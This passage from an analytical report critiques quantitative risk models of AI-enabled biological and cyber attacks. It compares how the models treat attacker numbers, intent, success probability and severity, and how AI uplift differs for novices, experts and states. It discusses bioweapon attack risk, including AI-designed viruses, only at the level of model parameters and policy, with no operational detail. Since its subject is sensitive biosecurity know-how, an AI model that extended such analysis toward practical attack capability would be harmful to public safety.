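*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) predates all of these models. It responds to a US executive order that called for a study of how AI could increase biological risk. The paper compares pairs of invented scenarios that differ only in whether the attacker uses AI. In each scenario, risk is the probability of completing five steps, from the idea to the release, multiplied by the consequences.

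His worked example uses the accuracy scores, out of ten, from OpenAI's 2024 trial with biologists and students. He treated each score as a probability, so a four became a 40% chance of completing the step. In 10,000 simulations, the average chance of completing all five steps was 0.5% without AI and 1.7% with it. He assumed that completing them would cause 100,000 deaths in both cases, which gives 500 expected deaths per scenario without AI and 1,700 with it.

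The gains in that trial were not statistically significant and might be due to chance, yet the risk here more than triples because the model multiplies the marks for five tasks together. The increase is equivalent to the average mark on each task rising from about 3.5 to 4.4. That is a gain of 28%, and 1.28 to the fifth power is 3.4.

The simulations could not reveal this weakness because their spread reflects how much participants' marks differed, not how precisely the trial measured the average. Walsh reports no sensitivity analysis. He also leaves out how many people would attempt an attack, so his figures are deaths per scenario, not per year.

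He writes that estimates of consequences should come with a lot of uncertainty, because they depend on how the public and governments respond. He also expects probability and consequences to be linked, since a more dangerous pathogen may be harder to obtain. He fixed the number of deaths only to make the comparison manageable.

### What a fixed parameter hides

The table shows how each modeller treats the four parameters. "Varies" means a parameter takes more than one value, either because AI changes it or because a simulation draws it at random. Three of the models combine the number of attackers and the attempt rate into a single figure for yearly attempts.

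| Model | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Success probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anterola and colleagues, cyber | Varies (combined) | Varies (combined) | Varies | Fixed |
| Jackson and colleagues | Omitted | Omitted | Varies | Omitted |
| Clymer and colleagues | Fixed (combined) | Fixed (combined) | Varies | Fixed |
| Kim and Potluri | Fixed (combined) | Fixed (combined) | Varies | Fixed for each agent |
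| Walsh | Omitted | Omitted | Varies | Fixed |

In a sensitivity analysis of any of the last four models, success probability would account for 100% of the uncertainty because it is the only parameter that varies. A fixed parameter has an interval of zero width, so its share of the log variance is zero however little anyone knows about it. An omitted parameter has no share either.

Suppose a modeller gives success probability a tenfold interval and fixes everything else. The result also has a tenfold interval, and success probability accounts for all of the uncertainty. If severity gets a hundredfold interval, like the one in GovAI's tables, the result widens to about 170-fold and success probability accounts for 20% of the uncertainty. If intent gets a hundredfold interval too, the result widens to 1,000-fold and that share falls to 11%. A modeller who fixed severity and intent would therefore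 report a far more precise estimate and recommend more research on success probability, the least uncertain of the three.

Modellers understandably concentrate on success probability, since tests of AI systems bear on it most directly. Holding the other parameters fixed does not distort an estimate of AI's multiplier if AI really leaves them unchanged. Fixing them is much harder to defend in the argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, where the company must show that the added harm stays below a set amount.

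## Novices, experts and states: how the ranking changes with the attacker

In GovAI's model, intent and severity account for about three-quarters of the log variance for attackers with biology PhDs. These parameters may matter less for novices or governments. Most people with access to an AI system have never worked in a laboratory, while governments have more money and staff than any other attacker.

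### Attackers without a biology PhD

Righetti also published intervals for people with STEM bachelor's degrees and for everyone else, so readers can calculate log-variance shares for all three groups. The last row shows how wide the interval for yearly deaths would be for each group. As before, the calculation assumes that the parameters are independent and log-normal.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Everyone else |
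|---|---|---|---|
| People able to do the laboratory work | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| Operational success | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Intent rate | 38% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 38% | 33% | 33% |
| Interval for yearly deaths | 1,700-fold | 2,900-fold | 3,200-fold |

Intent and severity tie for the largest share of the log variance in every group, but ability matters more for novices than the top row shows, because that row also includes uncertainty about the size of the group. The success rate alone accounts for just under 10% of the log variance for PhDs and about 21% for each of the other groups, because its interval spans a factor of 10 for PhDs and a factor of 40 for everyone else. The top row hides part of this difference because the number of PhDs is harder to estimate than the number of STEM graduates.

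Some of the difference arises because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A 40-fold interval fits easily around a central estimate of 1%, but around 20% it would run past 100%, so no modeller could be that unsure about PhDs while keeping the same central estimate.

Laboratory trials are therefore more informative about novices. Knowing the exact success rate of attackers with a STEM bachelor's degree would narrow the interval for the yearly deaths they cause from 2,900-fold to about 1,200-fold, a larger reduction than for PhDs. Knowing their exact intent rate would help more, narrowing the interval to about 680-fold.

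The ranking is so stable partly because Righetti gives all three groups the same intervals for severity and for the chance of an epidemic, and a hundredfold interval for intent. Only the intervals for the two kinds of ability can differ in width between groups, and neither is wider than a hundredfold. The table therefore doesn't show that uncertainty about intent and severity is really the same for a virologist and a school-leaver.

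His intent interval for everyone else is also odd. The central rate is 0.01 attempts per million people per year, a third of the rate for STEM bachelors, but both groups have the same interval, 0.003 to 0.3. The high end is 30 times the central rate and the low end is about a third of it, whereas a log-normal interval extends by the same factor in both directions. If the high end is right, the low end should be about 0.0003, and intent would account for 51% of this group's log variance. If the low end is right, the high end should be about 0.03, and intent would account for 12%, well behind severity (43%) and ability (34%). We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether intent ranks first or third for this group, the largest of the three.

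### Why AI might help novices most

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder and the point at which an attack becomes feasible to a gate the ladder must reach. Experts, organisations and states already have much of the ladder. AI can add some of the missing rungs, such as information and troubleshooting, but not materials or laboratories. The same AI system therefore adds different amounts of risk depending on who uses it.

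Novices have the most steps missing, and in a model that multiplies its parameters, the proportional change in a parameter determines its effect on the result. The table compares the changes in laboratory success from GovAI's first AI scenario, using Righetti's central values and leaving intent unchanged.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM bachelors |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, without AI and with it | 20% and 40% | 1% and 11% |
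| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 10 |
| Multiplier | 2 | 11 |
| Extra people able to carry out an attack | 20,000 | 520,000 |
| Expected attacks per 1,000 years | 6 and 12 | 1.6 and 17 |

AI adds twice as many percentage points to PhDs' chance of success as to STEM bachelors', but the risk from PhDs only doubles, while the risk from the bachelors rises elevenfold. The bachelors start with about a quarter of the PhDs' expected attacks and end with more than the PhDs. AI could multiply the PhDs' chance of success by at most five, which would take it to 100%. If they already have the 55 to 75% chance that the 12 experts in the earlier assessment estimated, AI could multiply it by at most 1.3 to 1.8.

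The ceiling on success rates explains only part of the contrast between novices and PhDs. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, have no upper limit, so comparing them separates the ceiling's effect from the rest. Going from 1% to 11% multiplies the novices' odds by about 12, whereas going from 20% to 40% multiplies the PhDs' odds by only 2.7. Righetti is therefore assuming that AI helps novices much more than experts, even after allowing for the ceiling. If AI also multiplied the PhDs' odds by 12, their success rate would rise to 75%, 3.8 times the original rate. On a logarithmic scale, the ceiling accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between the 11-fold and 2-fold increases in success rate, and Righetti's assumption accounts for the rest.

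Which group adds more risk depends on that assumption. If AI raised both groups' odds of success by the same factor, PhDs would go from 6 expected attacks per 1,000 years to 23, an increase of 17, compared with an increase of about 16 for STEM bachelors. The bachelors would again add more risk if their intent rate also doubled, as it does in his scenario.

AI may help experts less. They already know much of what it could tell them, and Righetti's doubling is close to the 1.7- to 2-fold gains Anthropic measured for trained biologists. But Anthropic measured scores on written work, not success rates in a laboratory. The evidence for novices is hardly better. CSIS cites a study in which AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virology protocol by 4.7, which would raise a 1% success rate to only 4.5%. In the large laboratory trial, AI had no clear effect.

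Righetti also chose to model lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. This choice was sensible, but it means his model can't show whether AI adds more risk through novices than through organisations or states. The intermediate cases may not follow a simple order, since the assessment that gave skilled individuals a 55 to 75% chance gave "somewhat capable groups" only 40 to 50%.

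AI uplift also adds more uncertainty for novices than for experts. If the multiplier for STEM bachelors could be anywhere from 0.75 to 11, it would account for about 10% of their log variance. For PhDs, a multiplier anywhere from 1 to the maximum of 5 would account for about 4%. Intent and severity would still contribute at least 30% each in both groups.

### Experts who could do more harm

This analysis assumes that an attack by an expert is no worse than one by a novice. But AI might let experts cause a much deadlier epidemic while leaving their success rate almost unchanged. Righetti distinguishes between spreading known skills to more people and extending what the most skilled can do, and he concentrates on the first.

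A fairly small change in severity would reverse the comparison. The elevenfold rise in STEM bachelors' success adds about 16 expected attacks per 1,000 years. If epidemics caused by PhDs became 3.6 times as deadly and nothing else changed, they would add as many deaths as those 16 attacks. In GovAI's second AI scenario, the central severity estimate rises fourfold, from 2.5 million deaths to 10 million.

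The interval widens too, from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Righetti applies this change to every group. If it and the scenario's wider interval for the chance of an epidemic applied only to PhDs, the ranking would differ between experts and novices. Severity would account for 57% of the log variance for PhDs and intent for 25%, while for STEM bachelors the two would remain tied for first at 33% each.

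It isn't obvious that severity should differ so much. Once a contagious disease is spreading, its course depends on the pathogen and the public health response, not on the training of whoever released it. To do more harm, an expert would have to choose or design a worse pathogen. Righetti suggests that future work could allow for more sophisticated attackers building deadlier viruses, but he doesn't estimate the difference.

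Recent research gives that idea limited support. CSIS describes work published in August 2026 in which scientists used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. AI can therefore design complete, functioning viruses, but the project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, none of which a novice would have. The result is also better evidence about who could benefit from AI than about how many people might die, because making a virus that works in a dish of bacteria is very different from predicting how a disease would spread among people.

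Anthropic and OpenAI divide their safety thresholds in the same way, with a lower one for help that lets people with basic training produce known weapons and a higher one for help that lets experts create new ones. Anterola and colleagues point out that many tests still measure how much AI helps novices, which leaves companies with little evidence about whether their models reach the higher threshold. Even a good test of experts would mostly measure what they could design, so the severity of an attack would remain uncertain.

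### Skill levels in the cyber models

The two main cyber models differ on which attackers AI helps most. Anterola and colleagues attribute 73% of the harm AI adds ($49.7 billion of $67.9 billion a year) to the two least skilled of their five levels of attacker. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern from amateurs to top state units.

Neither result is strong evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack to fit a total, and they call the dominance of low-skilled attackers a modelling choice rather than a finding. Their figures describe many small thefts and frauds, so low-skilled attackers dominate because there are many of them, not because each becomes especially dangerous.

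Murray and colleagues left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That was reasonable for a baseline, but it excludes the cases where AI could make the largest proportional difference, by making an attack possible for someone who previously had almost no chance. If an attacker's chance of success rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the multiplier is 1,000. Multipliers that large can't appear in a set of scenarios where every attacker is already fairly competent.

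The evidence is even weaker for state attackers, because the estimates of AI's effect on espionage come only from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues also used broader steps to model attacks by the most capable groups, because outsiders often don't know how these groups work. They published intervals for individual factors only for ransomware against small firms, so readers can't calculate each factor's share of the log-variance for state attacks.

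A further problem is that the scenarios measure harm in dollars, which works well for a ransom but less well for stolen defence secrets. The main harm from such a theft might be a military disadvantage years later, and a modeller would probably need a very wide interval to value that in dollars. Severity could then easily dominate the uncertainty about espionage, though no published calculation tests this.

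### Governments are not a population

There seems to be no published model of a state biological weapons programme that includes a sensitivity analysis. Righetti excludes states. Anterola and colleagues place state programmes at the top of four levels of biological attacker, but they give no figures for how often attackers at each level would attack or how much harm would follow. Any ranking of parameters for states in biology therefore rests on reasoning rather than model results.

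Multiplying the number of potential attackers by an intent rate makes sense for 20 million graduates. A modeller doesn't need to know which of them are dangerous, because an average over so many people is stable and one person's decision hardly affects another's. Neither condition holds for a handful of governments. Righetti cites estimates that South Africa's past biological weapons programme cost about $30 million, Iraq's $80 million, the American one $700 million and the Soviet one $35 billion. An average over programmes whose costs differ more than a thousandfold describes none of them. Governments also watch one another, so a war or the discovery of a programme could change several decisions at once.

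Capability and intent are also harder to separate for states, since a government that has spent years building a weapon has already shown some interest in having one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, and counts an actor's intentions and capabilities together as part of the threat. This avoids treating the two as independent, but it hides which is more uncertain.

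A government may want a weapon to threaten an enemy or deter an attack, without intending to use it. It can also cause harm by accident, as the Soviet Union did in 1979 when anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk. A misuse model covers only deliberate attacks, so it would miss the risk of accidents, which grows with every programme, whatever the government intends.

One alternative to an intent rate is to consider each government separately:

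$$H = \sum_s W_s \times U_s \times P_s \times D_s$$

Here $W_s$ is the chance that government $s$ has a usable weapon, $U_s$ the chance that it decides to use the weapon in a given year, $P_s$ the chance that the attack succeeds, and $D_s$ the expected number of deaths if it does. The table shows how the uncertainty might divide among the parameters, using intervals that are all invented. For simplicity, it replaces the separate values of $W_s$ with a single count of armed governments and treats those governments as alike.

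| Parameter | Invented 90% interval | Log-variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Governments with a usable weapon | 3 to 12 | 3% |
| Chance that each one uses it, per year | 0.01 to 1% | 29% |
| Success probability | 30 to 90% | 2% |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 10,000 to 10 million | 66% |

The exact shares mean little, but the contrast with novices probably holds for most plausible intervals. A capable state has a high chance of success, so that chance can't be very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty has to come from whether the state would attack and how far the harm would spread.

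History does little to narrow estimates of how often states would deliberately start an epidemic. Suppose five governments had each kept a programme for 50 years and none had done so. Those 250 programme-years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2% a year per programme, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero up to that limit. At the limit, the five programmes would start an epidemic about once every 17 years, roughly 40 times as often as lone attackers do in GovAI's baseline.

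### Deterrence and control over spread

The National Research Council's objection to fixed attack probabilities applies more strongly to a government, which has intelligence agencies and time to weigh the consequences. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) names two traditional ways to influence a government's decision. Deterrence by denial aims to convince an attacker that the attack would achieve little, and deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Punishment works only if the victim can identify who was responsible, and the report devotes a chapter to attribution.

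Suppose a government values a successful attack at 10 units and expects retaliation to cost it 50. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of being identified is below 20%. If analysts think that chance is between 10 and 40%, with every value equally likely, they should put the probability of an attack at one in three. If better concealment lowered the whole range by ten percentage points, the probability would double to two in three. If better forensic methods raised the range by ten percentage points, the probability would fall to zero.

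Real governments don't decide so mechanically, and many would refuse to use such a weapon whatever the odds. But the example shows why methods that suit lone attackers may fail for governments. A small change in one input can have no effect or can change the whole outcome, depending on how close the government is to its threshold, and one-at-a-time analysis can easily miss this. Log-variance shares don't work because expected harm is zero in every simulation run where the government holds back, and zero has no logarithm. Borgonovo's delta could still rank the inputs.

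A government's control over how far a pathogen spreads affects both the severity of an attack and the decision to attack. For example, an attack that kills 10,000 people at its target and has a 10% chance of setting off an uncontrolled epidemic with 10 million deaths would have an expected toll of 1.01 million, nearly all of it from the epidemic. If better control cut that chance to 1%, the expected toll would fall to 110,000. But the danger to its own people is one of a government's strongest reasons not to attack, so better control would probably also lead to more attacks. In this example, the government would have to become more than nine times as likely to attack before better control increased the expected harm. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, a model that treated severity and the chance of use as independent would overstate the uncertainty about yearly deaths.

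### What AI could change for a state

AI probably does little for the success rate of the most advanced programmes. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific judged in a 2016 review, quoted by Righetti, that states "clearly often have the ability" to acquire the necessary equipment and expertise. AI might matter more for a government with trained scientists and some industry but no programme, because it could help that government obtain a usable weapon sooner. That would increase the number of armed governments. This parameter contributes little to the uncertainty in the invented table, but risk rises in proportion to it, as it does with the other parameters.

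The closest analysis, a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that CSIS summarises, concerns nuclear weapons. They argue that AI could lower the technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. Combined with advanced manufacturing, it might also make a secret programme harder to detect. The comparison with biology is imperfect because a nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which AI can't supply and inspectors can look for. Biological programmes are already easier to hide, since much of their equipment also has ordinary medical uses, so AI may help less with concealment.

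Sherwood-Randall and colleagues emphasise a different change, arguing that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving many more actors capabilities that only state programmes once had. If so, an outbreak that today would point to a few governments could have many possible sources. A government might then expect to escape blame more easily, even if AI had not helped its own laboratories. In the deterrence example, that would have the same effect as better concealment.

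AI can also help expose states' weapons programmes. According to CSIS, the International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring machine learning to analyse satellite images and inspection data. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no comparable inspectorate, so any similar benefit in biology would depend mostly on national intelligence agencies and disease surveillance. AI's effect on the likelihood of an attack by a state may depend on whether it does more to hide programmes or to expose them, and no published misuse model includes a parameter for either.
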